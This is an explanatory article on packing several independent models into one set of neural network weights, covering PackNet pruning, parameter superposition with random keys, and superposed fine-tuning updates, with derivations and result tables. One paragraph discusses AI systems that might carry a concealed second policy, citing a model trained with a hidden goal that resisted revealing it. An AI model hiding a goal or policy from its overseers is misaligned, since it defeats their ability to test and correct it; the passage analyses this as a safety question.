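# Packing several independent models into one set of neural network weights

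## What it means for one network to hold several models

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set by training. Usually one network does one job, but a single set of weights can also store several models, each trained for its own task and retrievable on its own. Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, put four image-classification tasks into one network. Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Supermasks in Superposition*, put in up to 2,500, though these tasks were very similar, all using the same handwritten digits with the pixels rearranged differently each time. The network whose weights hold the models is called the host network, and the models inside it are called packed models. A selector picks out one packed model. It may be a key (a vector, matrix or seed that transforms the inputs or the weights),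 a mask that switches some weights off, a permutation that reorders the weights, or a signal that the network computes for itself.

### Layers, loss and accuracy

Most of a network's computation happens in layers. A layer takes a list of N numbers, x, and multiplies it by a matrix W with M rows and N columns, which gives M new numbers, y = Wx. Each new number is a weighted sum of the inputs, and its weights are one row of W. The layer then applies a nonlinearity, commonly one that replaces every negative number with zero. If x is (1, 2) and the rows of W are (3, −1) and (−1, 0), then y is (1, −1) and the layer outputs (1, 0), which becomes the next layer's input. Without the nonlinearities, all the layers together would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication.

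The numbers that a layer outputs are called features. In an image classifier, a feature might be large when the picture contains a wheel or a texture with no name. The weights are stored and stay the same from one input to the next, while the network computes the features again for each input. The definition of independence below depends on this distinction.

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, and that measure is the loss. For a classifier, whose last layer gives a probability for each possible answer, Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020), in *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, write it as

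L(θ) = E[−log p(y | x)] + R(θ)

Here θ is all the weights, p(y | x) is the probability the network gives to the correct answer y for the input x, E is the average over the training examples, and R is a penalty, such as one on large weights. If the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, that example adds about 0.1 to the loss before averaging. If the probability is 0.01, it adds 4.6. Gradient descent changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands of times.

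Accuracy is the share of test examples, kept out of training, that the network classifies correctly, and error is the share it classifies incorrectly. Accuracy is simpler than the loss but less sensitive. If the probability of the right answer falls from 0.99 to 0.6, the loss on that example rises fiftyfold, but the example still counts as correct, so accuracy doesn't change. Packing experiments mostly report accuracy, which can fail to show a slight decline in the network's predictions.

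### Spare weights, and why networks forget

A network is over-parameterised when it has more weights than its task needs. The usual evidence comes from pruning, which means setting some of the weights to zero. Mallya and Lazebnik pruned VGG-16, an image classifier trained on the thousand categories of ImageNet. They sorted the weights in each layer by absolute size, zeroed the smallest 50% or 75%, and retrained the rest. The network's error was 28.42% before pruning, 29.33% with half the weights zeroed and 30.87% with three quarters zeroed.

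Havasi and colleagues infer from pruning results that a network should have room for three or four independent sub-networks, since pruning can remove 70 to 80% of its connections without harm. They calculated this capacity rather than measuring it, and the calculation assumes that the leftover weights serve the next model as well as the kept ones serve the first. When they trained several sub-networks inside one network, each got slowly worse as the number rose. Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019) say in *Superposition of many models into one* that nobody had managed to train a small network from scratch to the accuracy of its over-parameterised counterpart, although pruning a large network after training can produce a small one that accurate. The extra weights may well do something useful during training, even if the finished network doesn't need them.

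Even if a network has room for a second task, training it on the first task and then on the second fails badly. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) describes catastrophic forgetting as the tendency of neural networks to lose earlier learning rapidly and drastically when they learn something new. Training on the second task moves the weights towards values that suit that task, and its loss does not penalise damage to the first. Hinton and others guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out, but McCloskey and Cohen, and independently Ratcliff, showed around 1990 that they do not, even after a little training on the new data.

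A network can forget one task after learning another even when it has room for both. As van de Ven and colleagues stress, the same network learns both tasks if their examples arrive mixed together. Networks much larger than those of 1990 also forget. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) studied language models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and found that much of the forgetting occurs in the output weights for tokens (words and word fragments) that are rare in the new text. A change to the training procedure removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in the settings where training was stable.

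### When two models are independent

Two models in one host network are independent if they share weights but no features, and if replacing either one with a different model would not change what the other must compute.

Models packed into one network are independent if the job each has to do stays the same whatever the other models are. Suppose a bird classifier uses an edge detector that belongs to a car classifier. If a speech recogniser replaces the car classifier, the bird classifier has to detect edges for itself. Its job has grown, so the two classifiers were not independent. Independent models can still interfere with each other, which means they cause errors in one another because they share weights. This interference may make a model slightly worse at its job without changing what the job is.

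Two separate networks meet every part of this definition except the shared weights, and they are the standard for judging packing. Ordinary multi-task learning does not meet the requirement for separate features, because it shares them by design. *Multi-Task Learning for Sparsely-Labeled Time Series* (2026) describes its most common form as a single model that makes the predictions for all tasks and is trained on all their data at once. This saves memory, and the common features can improve performance on related tasks, but sharing also makes it more likely that learning one task will worsen performance on another.

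One way to check whether a network holds separate models is to remove the weights that one function needs and see whether the other still works. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained networks to do two additions, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. They then froze the weights and learned a mask that kept only what the first addition needed. When they deleted those weights, an ordinary feedforward network still got 94% of the second additions right but only 20% of the first. Without being trained to separate the two, the network had learned the same operation twice, in largely different weights, when one shared adder would have been enough. In a companion experiment, in which addition and multiplication used the same inputs and outputs, the two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in between.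 Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the tasks are.

A classifier with two output heads, meaning two final layers on top of one common body, does not meet the definition, because both heads use the same features from the body. Havasi and colleagues built such a network with three heads, all trained on the same task, and the heads gave nearly identical predictions on every test image. (Heads with unrelated tasks would disagree far more, but they would still fail the definition because they would still share features.) They then changed the network to take in three different images at once, with each head classifying its own, so features of the other images no longer helped a head. When they held some of the images fixed and varied another, almost every internal value responded to one image only. The heads had become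 separate sub-networks, which took 0.03% more parameters in the version they counted.

A network that reads two languages, such as French and Chinese, does not hold two separate models either, though this is less obvious. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when its model Claude was asked for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2025) found that the sharing is concentrated in the middle layers, while the early and late layers are more specific to one language. Changing a few features near the output could suppress one language and substitute another. These features resemble a selector, but they select how the answer is put into words, and most of the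 model that produces the answer stays the same.

In the third case, shuffling the weights within each layer of a trained image classifier, according to a fixed permutation, produces a working classifier for a different set of images. Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020), in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, trained networks to do this by minimizing the sum of two losses, one for the network in its normal order and one for the same network in its shuffled order. The two models share every weight but no features, because a weight that helps to detect an edge in one order multiplies something unrelated in the other. Replacing the second task with a third would leave the first model's task unchanged, so the two models count as independent. If the permutation left every weight in place, the two models would be identical and the method would become multi-task learning.

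Deleting weights doesn't work as a test here because the models need the same weights, so Guo and colleagues used an indirect check. They trained several shuffled models on the same task and averaged their predictions, which helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. The gain was comparable to that from averaging separately trained networks. This is good evidence that the models are not copies of one another, though it is weaker than examining the network's internals, as Havasi and colleagues did.

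### Three ways of packing and four costs

Cheung and colleagues add models together by transforming each model's weights with its own key and summing the results into one matrix. Applying a model's key to that matrix later recovers an approximate copy of its weights. Mallya and Lazebnik divide the network among tasks by pruning it after each task and using the freed weights for the next. In their version of masking, Wortsman and colleagues leave a network of random weights unchanged and learn which weights to keep for each task.

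Some of these methods fit the definition better than others. In *PackNet*, later tasks also use the weights of earlier ones, so removing the first task would disrupt the last, although the last can be removed without affecting the first. Shuffling is most similar to adding, with the permutation serving as the key.

The baseline for any method is a separate network for each task. Van de Ven and colleagues observe that if the task is always known, separate networks forget nothing, so a shared network is worth using only if it offers a better tradeoff between performance and resources. Four factors affect this tradeoff.

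Lost accuracy is the most commonly reported drawback of packing. Mallya and Lazebnik pruned their ImageNet network by 75%, then added classifiers for birds, cars and flowers. The errors on these three tasks were 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points higher than those of separate networks.

Extra storage is the space the host network and its selectors take up beyond that of a single model. *PackNet* stored four tasks in 595 MB, compared with 562 MB for one network and 2,173 MB for four. Selectors can be large. In Cheung and colleagues' method, a layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs has a million weights. A key made of plus and minus ones adds a thousand numbers per model for that layer, while a general rotation adds a million, as many as a second layer would need.

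Holding several models in one network can require extra computation during training or during use. Mallya and Lazebnik's method, which prunes and retrains the network, took about one and a half times as long to train as simple fine-tuning. It adds no arithmetic during use, but it runs one task at a time, so four answers about one picture take four passes through the network. The three-headed network of Havasi and colleagues gives all its answers in one pass.

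Selecting the right model is the easiest requirement to overlook, because in many experiments the experimenter tells the program which task is coming. Without that help, the network has to infer the task from the input. Van de Ven and colleagues report that this is often particularly difficult, because the network must distinguish kinds of data that never appeared together in training. But Wortsman and colleagues could often find the right mask among 2,500 with a single calculation. They blend all the masks and calculate which one would make the output most confident if given more weight. Their masks had been trained on clearly distinct rearrangements of the pixels, which must have helped.

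The resources that an extra model takes up also matter because of a worry that an AI system might carry a second policy, which it can switch to but does not show in ordinary training and testing. A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. Anthropic describes a variant of Claude, trained to pursue a hidden goal, that was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked. Because that goal was trained in deliberately, the example leaves open whether training would ever produce a concealed policy unintentionally. Some people expect that it would not, because such a policy uses capacity and computation that could have gone into the main task, so training should remove it. The strength of this argument depends on how much the policy uses. Packing experiments measure how much of a network's resources a second, unrelated behaviour takes up, but a model with a concealed policy would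 get no key from an experimenter and would have to work out for itself when to switch.

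## Adding models together and retrieving them with keys

Parameter superposition, the method of Cheung and colleagues, adds models into one matrix. Adding them without keys would ruin every model, because nothing in the total separates one model's weights from another's. With random keys, reversing one key's transformation recovers that key's model and leaves the others scrambled. The scrambled weights do much less damage than one might expect.

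Suppose that K tasks each need their own weight matrix for a layer, and call these matrices W₁, W₂ and so on. Task i also has a key, Cᵢ, which is a random matrix that has nothing to do with the task. The layer stores only the sum

W = Σᵢ Wᵢ Cᵢ⁻¹

where Cᵢ⁻¹ is the matrix that reverses the effect of Cᵢ. To run model k, the network multiplies W by Cₖ. In model k's own term the key and its inverse cancel, which leaves Wₖ. Every other term keeps a mismatched pair, Cᵢ⁻¹Cₖ. The output for an input x is then

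y = W Cₖ x = Wₖ x + ε

where Wₖx is the wanted output and ε is the sum of Wᵢ Cᵢ⁻¹ Cₖ x over every model i other than k. This residual is the interference.

The keys are rotations in a broad sense that includes reflections. They change the direction of a vector but not its length, so they can't amplify the interference. Applying them also takes little compute. Since (WCₖ)x equals W(Cₖx), the network can transform the input without computing Wₖ. In a deep network, every layer transforms its own input with its own key.

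The simplest key is a random list of plus and minus ones, one for each input. Take a single neuron with four inputs. Model A has the weights (3, 1, 2, −1) and the key (+, −, +, −), and model B has the weights (1, 2, −1, 2) and the key (+, +, −, −). Multiplying each model's weights by its key gives (3, −1, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 1, −2), which add up to (4, 1, 3, −1). Applying A's key to the sum gives (4, −1, 3, 1). All four weights are wrong, and the errors (1, −2, 1, 2) are B's weights with scrambled signs. On the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the errors partly cancel, and A outputs 7 instead of 5. In a wider layer, the individual weights are just as wrong, but the weighted sum improves because more of the errors cancel.

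### Four kinds of key

Cheung and colleagues tried four kinds of key, which differ mainly in how much storage they need. Here M is the number of inputs to the layer and N is the number of outputs, as in their parameter count (their definition of W swaps the letters).

| Method | What the key does to the input | Numbers needed for the weights | Added for each further model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Rotates it as a whole in a random direction | MN | M² |
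| Complex | Turns each entry through its own random angle | 2MN | M |
| Powers of one key | Turns each entry through k times a fixed angle | 2MN | 1 |
| Plus and minus ones | Flips the signs of random entries | MN | M |
| Separate networks | (no key) | MN | MN |

A complex key multiplies each input by a complex number of length one, which rotates the input by an angle. The weights must then be complex too, which doubles the storage because each weight takes two ordinary numbers. Keys of plus and minus ones are the special case in which every angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and they need only one bit per input. When the keys are powers of one key, all the models share a list of angles and model k multiplies them by k, so each new model adds only one number. A permutation of the inputs is also a rotation, and Guo and colleagues used permutations as secret keys.

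In narrow networks, with 256 units per layer, full rotations gave slightly better accuracy than complex keys, which did slightly better than keys made of plus and minus ones. However, rotations are too large to save any space in a square layer. Cheung and colleagues left them out as impractical in networks of 2,000 units, where the differences among the other keys were negligible.

### How large the interference is

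For keys of plus and minus ones, the size of the interference follows from a short calculation. Consider one neuron. Let w be its weights in the wanted model and v its weights in one other model. Reading v with the wrong key multiplies the j-th weight by a sign rⱼ, the product of the two keys' signs for that input, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The other model then adds this error to the neuron's output:

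ε = Σⱼ rⱼ vⱼ xⱼ

Each sign averages to zero over the possible keys, so the error does too, and the interference doesn't push the output in any particular direction on average. Its typical size comes from the average of ε². Squaring the sum produces products such as r₁r₂v₁v₂x₁x₂, and these average to zero because r₁ and r₂ are independent. Only the squared terms survive, since rⱼ² is always 1:

average of ε² = Σⱼ vⱼ² xⱼ²

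If large weights coincide with large inputs no more often than chance, the mean squared error is about ‖v‖²‖x‖²/M, where ‖v‖ is the length of v. In the four-input example it is 10, so the typical error is √10, or about 3.2, and the actual error was 2. The errors from different models are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add. If all K models have weight vectors of similar length, the typical interference is ‖w‖‖x‖√((K − 1)/M).

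The wanted output is w·x, and its size is η‖w‖‖x‖. The number η measures the alignment of weights and input: it is 1 if they point along the same line and 0 if they are perpendicular. Dividing the interference by the wanted output gives

noise / signal ≈ √((K − 1)/M) / η

With 1,024 inputs, the ratio is 0.031/η for two models and 0.22/η for fifty. It does not depend on the other models' tasks, so a speech recogniser disturbs a bird classifier exactly as much as a second bird classifier with equally large weights would.

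The amount of noise relative to signal depends heavily on η. With fifty models, the noise is 44% as large as the signal if η is 0.5, and more than twice as large as the signal if η is 0.1. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have an alignment of 1/32, or 0.031, so if a neuron's weights had no relation to its input, the noise from one other model would be as large as the signal. Superposition works only because training aligns weights with the inputs that matter, which is easier when the inputs vary in few directions. Cheung and colleagues consider it a mild assumption that natural signals such as images and speech vary in this way. By the same formula, for a fixed η and a fixed tolerance for noise, a layer twice as wide holds about twice as many models.

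The paper's appendix is inconsistent about η. It gives the variance of the interference from one model as ‖w‖²‖x‖² times η²/M for keys of plus and minus ones, η/M for complex keys and 1/M for rotations. The value for rotations agrees with the calculation above. The derivation of η²/M in effect assumes that all the products of weight and input in a neuron's sum have the same sign, which would be unusual in a trained network. This error makes the noise-to-signal ratio independent of alignment, which hides the condition that the method relies on.

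### Training the models in place

The formula describes the result of training K models separately and then adding them. In their experiments, Cheung and colleagues instead trained a single stored matrix on one task after another, switching to each task's key before training on it.

Their analysis shows why this can work. When a training step changes the stored matrix, the change read through the key in use is nearly the same step the model would have taken on its own. With keys made of plus and minus ones, this is because flipping a sign twice restores it. Read through any other key, the step has random signs, so its effect on the other models mostly cancels.

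Training in place should also do better than adding finished models. Because the keys stay fixed, a given input always produces the same interference. The loss includes the effects of that interference, so gradient descent can adjust the new model to offset what comes from the earlier ones. The new model also starts from a scrambled copy of the existing weights and changes only what it needs to, so the earlier models are disturbed by those changes rather than by a whole extra weight matrix. The earlier models are not adjusted in return, which leaves the first task most exposed to damage. Cheung and colleagues report no trial of adding finished models, so the size of the advantage is unmeasured, and their accuracies do not directly test the formula.

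### What the experiments measured

Their main benchmark was permuted MNIST, the same kind of rearranged handwritten digits that Wortsman and colleagues used for their 2,500 tasks. Networks with two hidden layers learned fifty of these tasks one after another, training for a thousand steps on each. An ordinary network forgot the first task, and widening its hidden layers from 128 to 2,048 units helped only slightly. Networks with plus-and-minus-one keys forgot much less, and with 2,048 units their accuracy on the first task was almost unchanged after they had learned the other 49.

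The effect of width fits the formula. With fifty models, the noise-to-signal ratio is 0.62/η in a layer with 128 inputs and 0.15/η in one with 2,048. The input layer always has 784 inputs, one per pixel, which gives a ratio of 0.25/η, so in the widest networks it is the noisiest layer relative to its signal.

After all fifty tasks, Cheung and colleagues also measured the average accuracy on the last ten. It was 97.6% with plus-and-minus-one keys, 97.4% with complex keys and 97.2% with powers of one key, compared with 61.8% for the standard network. For two earlier remedies for forgetting, they list figures of 97.0% and 97.2% from another paper. Both remedies penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Neither uses keys, and Wortsman and colleagues point out that neither requires knowing at test time which task an image comes from. If one ordinary network can reach 97% on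 many of these tasks, high accuracy on them is weak evidence that the keys have kept the models separate.

Permuted MNIST is a weak test for other reasons too. Every task is the same easy problem with the pixels rearranged and the same ten answers. Rearranging the pixels is itself a rotation of the input, so the tasks already differ in much the way that keys would make them differ. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes the tasks as equally difficult and, when fully permuted, extremely different. It also cites earlier work suggesting that forgetting is worst between two tasks of intermediate similarity. Real tasks are often moderately similar, and they also vary in difficulty.

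A trial on colour photographs comes closer to the case of unrelated tasks. Cheung and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, on the ten categories of the CIFAR-10 dataset, then on four separate sets of ten categories from CIFAR-100, with 20,000 steps for each. A standard network lost most of its ability on CIFAR-10, and the loss was still severe, though smaller, when each task had its own output layer. With plus-and-minus-one keys and one shared output layer, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was almost unaffected. However, the trial used only five tasks, and the result covers only the first, so it gives little evidence of how well the network learned the other four.

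Another experiment used pictures of clothing that rotated slowly, making a full turn every thousand training steps. Ten keys, each used for a tenth of the turn, kept the network accurate. When Cheung and colleagues gave every step its own key, storing a thousand models, accuracy fell but stayed above that of a standard network. They suggest that each model had too little data and that interference had grown. Blending the keys of neighbouring steps recovered some of the lost accuracy. Blended keys are no longer nearly perpendicular, so neighbouring models can share what they learn, which makes them less independent.

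The question of how many models fit was left open, with the comment that the answer probably depends on the architecture and the kind of task. Wen, Rios and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial Perturbation Network for designing general adaptive artificial intelligence systems*, tested the method on a hundred permuted-MNIST tasks. They argue that superposition eventually runs out of capacity. To address this, they add a short list of task-specific numbers to each layer's sums, which requires about 0.3% more parameters per task. They report that superposition with these additions performed 30.14% better than superposition alone. A fixed list of numbers can't cancel errors that vary from image to image, so the gain suggests that part of the interference was a constant shift in the features. The calculation above would miss such a shift because it averages over all possible keys.

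In all these cases, someone has to supply the right key. Cheung and colleagues leave a general method for choosing it automatically outside the scope of their work. Wortsman and colleagues report that their networks, which could infer the task, were more accurate on permuted MNIST than methods that are told the task, including superposition. *Lifelong Learning Without a Task Oracle* (2020) keeps superposition and adds a second model, which requires its own resources, to infer from the image which task it belongs to and therefore which key to apply.

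### Superposing changes to a shared base

Most models in use today begin as copies of a large pretrained model, and fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) then alters the copies slightly. Zhou, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *RanDeS*, apply superposition to these alterations. If Θ₀ stands for all the weights of the base and Θᵢ for those of the i-th fine-tuned model, the difference is Δᵢ = Θᵢ − Θ₀. The method transforms each difference with its own random key Oᵢ, adds the results, and recovers model i as

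Θ₀ + λ Oᵢ⁻¹ Σⱼ Oⱼ Δⱼ

Here λ is a scaling factor between 0.1 and 1 that Zhou and colleagues tune on held-out data. A smaller λ reduces the noise but also weakens the difference that the user wants. Because the keys act only on the differences, the base and the sum are stored separately and together take up nearly twice as much space as the base alone. Each further model adds almost no storage, since a random seed is enough to regenerate its key.

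The keys combine two operations. One flips the signs of randomly chosen columns in each weight matrix, as Cheung and colleagues did. The other shuffles the layers, so that the change meant for one layer is stored in the position of another layer of the same type. Zhou and colleagues tested the combination on the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and reported average accuracy on up to twenty image-classification tasks.

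| | 8 tasks | 14 tasks | 20 tasks | Storage for 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model without fine-tuning | 64.5% | 68.1% | 65.2% | 1.59 GB |
| Differences added without keys | 84.0% | 79.1% | 73.8% | 1.59 GB |
| Differences added with keys | 94.3% | 93.0% | 93.5% | 2.87 GB |
| Separate fine-tuned models | 94.4% | 93.5% | 94.2% | 25.84 GB |

With twenty tasks, the packed models reach 93.5% accuracy in a ninth of the space that separate models need to reach 94.2%. The gap widens from 0.1 points at eight tasks to 0.5 at fourteen and 0.7 at twenty, as expected if the noise grows with the number of models. Adding the differences without keys lowers accuracy by twenty points, so accuracy clearly depends on the keys. The tasks also differ from one another (car models, satellite images, traffic signs, textures and others), which makes this a much better test than rearranged digits.

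The method did less well on GPT-2, an older language model. Seven fine-tuned versions averaged 82.0% on text classification separately and 76.6% when packed. Sign flips alone gave 71.3%, barely better than the 70.0% from adding the differences without keys. On CLIP, sign flips alone had given 93.4%. In judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, the packed GPT-2 scored 61.0%, against 80.4% for a separate model. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on unidentified properties that weights acquire in fine-tuning, so the small loss on CLIP can't be used to predict the loss on another network.

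The shared base also weakens the claim of independence. The differences are independent of one another, because each comes from its own fine-tuning run and replacing one does not change what the others are meant to do. But the complete models all depend on the base's features. The base alone gets 65.2% of the answers right on the twenty tasks, and every difference would be useless without it. The host therefore holds one large model and twenty corrections to it. Adding all twenty corrections nearly doubles the storage. Twenty unrelated models would each have to learn visual features from scratch, and *RanDeS* does not measure what that would require.

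The base also reduces interference. If the corrections are a tenth as long as the base weights, they cause a tenth of the interference that complete models of that size would, so the abilities that come from the base are fairly safe. The corrections themselves aren't protected in this way, because each is subject to interference from others of about the same size. For twenty corrections in a layer with 1,024 inputs, the ratio of interference to signal is 0.14/η, where η is now the alignment of the correction with the input.

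*Towards Reversible Model Merging For Low-rank Weights* (2025) uses what the fine-tuned models have in common, which random keys ignore. It takes a matching piece from each of n models, written as a list of r numbers, and finds p lists from which all n pieces can be approximately rebuilt. It then stores those p lists and p coefficients per model, which takes p(r + n) numbers instead of the rn needed to store the pieces separately. With twenty models, pieces of sixteen numbers and four shared lists, the total falls from 320 to 144. This should work well for related models but poorly for unrelated ones, which have little in common. Random keys are better for packing unrelated models because their noise does not depend on how similar the models are.

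### Updates that need no key

Two papers from 2026 extend the idea. *Superposed Latent Autoencoder* (2026) uses random signs and permutations to store the compressed codes of several data examples, rather than several models, in one block of numbers. In *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models*, Watanabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) apply the idea to models without using keys.

Watanabe and colleagues took seven versions of CLIP that had the same architecture but had learned from different collections of images. They fine-tuned each version on eight tasks, training a separate update for each task with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This method freezes the pretrained weights and adds to some of them the product of two thin matrices. The inner dimension of that product is the rank, and a low rank keeps the update small. They used a rank of 16. For each task, they added the seven versions' updates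 without transforming them and applied the same sum to all seven versions.

The sum gave the versions an average accuracy of 90.06%, compared with 90.34% when each had only its own update and 59.85% when it had none. The sum of the other six updates, without a version's own, gave it 59.91%, practically no improvement. Each version benefited only from its own part of the sum, so in effect the frozen network served as the key.

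In *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026) offer an explanation that again involves random signs and permutations. The attention layers of these models consist of heads that each work with 64 internal numbers. Reordering those numbers or flipping their signs, with matching changes to the weights that read them, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Nothing makes independently pretrained networks settle on the same order and signs. If each network's order and signs are random, their updates look as though random keys had already scrambled them. On that assumption, and with updates spread evenly over the heads, Kawamoto and colleagues show that the cosine between two updates (1 for parallel vectors, 0 for perpendicular ones) averages zero and typically stays below about 0.0074. Watanabe and colleagues had measured an average absolute cosine of 0.0013 between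 updates for different versions, and 0.424 between two updates for the same version and task that started from different random seeds.

This is limited evidence about packing, because each sum contains only seven updates for one task, and the selector is a complete pretrained network, far larger than anything it selects. Even when updates are nearly perpendicular, a network may still be affected by those trained for other versions. Watanabe and colleagues trained a single update jointly for all seven versions, and it reached 89.34%, so a direction that helps one version can affect another. They also warn that effects too weak to notice with seven updates could add up with many more.

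The plain sum also saves no space in LoRA's compact form, because adding seven rank-16 updates gives a matrix of rank up to 112. Kawamoto and colleagues therefore compressed the sum by keeping only its strongest components. At rank 16, the size of a single update, accuracy was 89.55%, which is 0.79 points below that of separate updates. Accuracy was 88.27% at rank 8, 82.66% at rank 4, and 67.64% at rank 1, not far above that of the networks without any update.

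## Dividing the weights among tasks by pruning

In parameter superposition, every model uses every weight, and random keys keep the interference small. PackNet (Mallya and Lazebnik) gives each task its own weights, which later tasks can use but can't change. This removes all interference with earlier tasks.

### The procedure

PackNet takes the tasks one at a time and goes through four steps for each:

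1. Train the free weights on the task. Weights frozen for earlier tasks also contribute to the output, but they stay fixed.
2. In every layer, set the smallest of the newly trained weights, typically 50% or 75% of them, to zero.
3. Retrain the remaining new weights to recover the lost accuracy, with about half as many passes through the data as in step 1.
4. Freeze these weights permanently. The weights set to zero are free for the next task.

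Mallya and Lazebnik illustrate the procedure with a filter of 25 weights, all of which are free for the first task. After training on that task, pruning 60% of the weights leaves ten frozen and fifteen free. Training on the second task changes only the fifteen free weights, but the network also uses the ten frozen ones. Pruning a third of the fifteen then leaves the second task with ten weights of its own and frees five. These five are trained on the third task, which also uses the other twenty.

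Each task also has its own output layer. All tasks share the biases (constants added to each neuron's sum), which stay fixed after the first task. Learning separate biases for each task made almost no difference to the errors.

Later training can't damage an earlier task, because the program sets the weights of all later tasks to zero before it runs the earlier one. This restores the exact network that PackNet froze, so every input gives the same output as before. Other methods, such as Learning without Forgetting, only discourage damage. Learning without Forgetting trains the whole network on the new task and penalises changes in the outputs for old tasks. When Mallya and Lazebnik used it to add classifiers for birds, cars and flowers to VGG-16, the error on ImageNet rose from 28.42% to 39.23%.

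PackNet runs one task at a time because each task needs different weights switched on. Suppose a neuron's ImageNet weights contribute −2 to its sum and its bird weights contribute 3. After the nonlinearity, the neuron outputs 0 for the ImageNet task, which uses only its own weights, and 1 for the bird task, which uses both. The next layer needs a different input for each task, and the network can't recover the ImageNet contribution of −2 from the bird task's output of 1.

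Removing whole filters instead of single weights would avoid this problem, because the old filters could then run without input from the new ones. But Mallya and Lazebnik could remove only about 30% of VGG-16's filters without doing much worse on ImageNet, and nearly all of these were in the last few layers. A bird classifier added in the freed space had an error of 35.73%, compared with 24.23% when they pruned single weights.

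### How much each task gets

If PackNet prunes a fraction pₖ of the weights trained for task k, the share of the network that task k keeps is

(1 − pₖ) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ₋₁

and the share still free afterwards is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ. Two pruning schedules give these shares:

| Pruned after each task | First task | Second task | Third task | Still free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, 75%, 75% | 25% | 18.75% | 14.06% | 42.19% |
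| 50%, 75%, 75% | 50% | 12.5% | 9.38% | 28.13% |

The VGG-16 layers divided among the tasks contain about 134 million weights, so even the smaller remainder gives a fourth task about 38 million to train. With 75% pruning, the number of free weights shrinks with each task but never quite reaches zero. After ten tasks, 5.6% of the network would be free, and the tenth task would have kept 1.9%. Giving every task an equal share is possible only if the number of tasks is known in advance.

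### What the image classifiers lost

Mallya and Lazebnik started with VGG-16 trained on ImageNet and added the other three tasks in all six possible orders. The table gives the average error for each task. For both PackNet columns, they pruned 75% of the weights trained for each added task.

| Task | New output layer only | PackNet, ImageNet pruned by 50% | PackNet, ImageNet pruned by 75% | Separate networks |
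|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.42% | 29.33% | 30.87% | 28.42% |
| Birds | 36.76% | 25.72% | 24.95% | 22.57% |
| Cars | 56.42% | 18.08% | 15.75% | 13.97% |
| Flowers | 20.50% | 10.09% | 9.75% | 8.65% |

Pruning more of the ImageNet classifier's weights frees more of them for later tasks but makes the classifier less accurate. Pruning 75% instead of 50% raised its error by 1.54 points and lowered the errors on cars, birds and flowers by 2.33, 0.77 and 0.34 points. At 75%, its error was 2.45 points higher than that of a separate network, a larger gap than for any of the added tasks. Adding more tasks doesn't raise its error further, because training on them doesn't change its weights.

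A task tends to have a higher error the later it is added, which an average over the orders doesn't show. With ImageNet pruned by 50%, the error on cars was 16.00% when cars came directly after ImageNet, 18.34% when one other task came in between and 19.91% when two did. The last figure is almost six points higher than the error of a separate network. Moving a task from first to last among the three added tasks raised its error by three points on average.

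DenseNet-121, which has about a sixteenth as many parameters as VGG-16, lost only 0.04 points on ImageNet when pruned by 50%, so pruning can work without the excess size of VGG-16, an old and wasteful design. For the tasks added to DenseNet-121, the errors on birds and cars were 2.1 and 2.4 points higher than those of separate networks. The error on flowers was slightly lower in the packed network, both here and in ResNet-50. Mallya and Lazebnik suspect that a full network overfits the flower data, which contains only 2,040 training images.

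A much larger second task gave a similar result. Places365 has 1.8 million training pictures of scenes, more than ImageNet has of objects. Adding it to a VGG-16 that had been pruned by 75% gave an error of 46.99% on Places365, compared with 46.35% for a separate network, although the packed version trained for only 10 passes through the data and the separate one for 60 to 90. A network trained on both datasets at once, sharing all its weights, had a lower Places365 error of 45.98%, but its ImageNet error of 33.49% was higher than the packed network's.

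### Reuse and free room

The low errors on later tasks may depend a lot on the frozen weights, so they don't show that a network can hold several unrelated models efficiently. The frozen features are clearly useful. A bird classifier that added only a new output layer to the ImageNet network identified the correct species, out of 200, 63% of the time. But a car classifier built the same way was wrong more than half the time, so these features aren't enough. Retraining free weights in the convolutional layers, which compute the earlier features, reduced the errors most, so the new tasks needed different features from an early stage.

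Mallya and Lazebnik also tried pruning the weights for an added task much more heavily. They trained the free half of VGG-16 on the task, removed 90% of those weights and retrained the rest, which left the task with 5% of the network. The error rose from 24.13% to 24.72% on birds and from 15.75% to 17.84% on cars. They take this as evidence of effective transfer from ImageNet. They are probably right, but 5% of VGG-16 is still 6.7 million weights, nearly as many as in a complete DenseNet-121. A better test of transfer would repeat the experiment with the frozen weights set to zero, but they do not report one. Comparing PackNet with the separate networks doesn't show how much transfer helps either, because those networks were also fine-tuned from the ImageNet model.

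Cars had an error of 17.84% when it was added directly after ImageNet and kept 6.7 million weights. When it was added last, its error rose to 19.91%, even though it kept at least 9.4 million. The number of weights a task keeps therefore can't fully explain its error. When added last, Cars also had fewer free weights during training (38 million instead of 67 million) and had to work with frozen bird and flower weights that may not have suited it. Either could have raised the error.

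### Packing control policies

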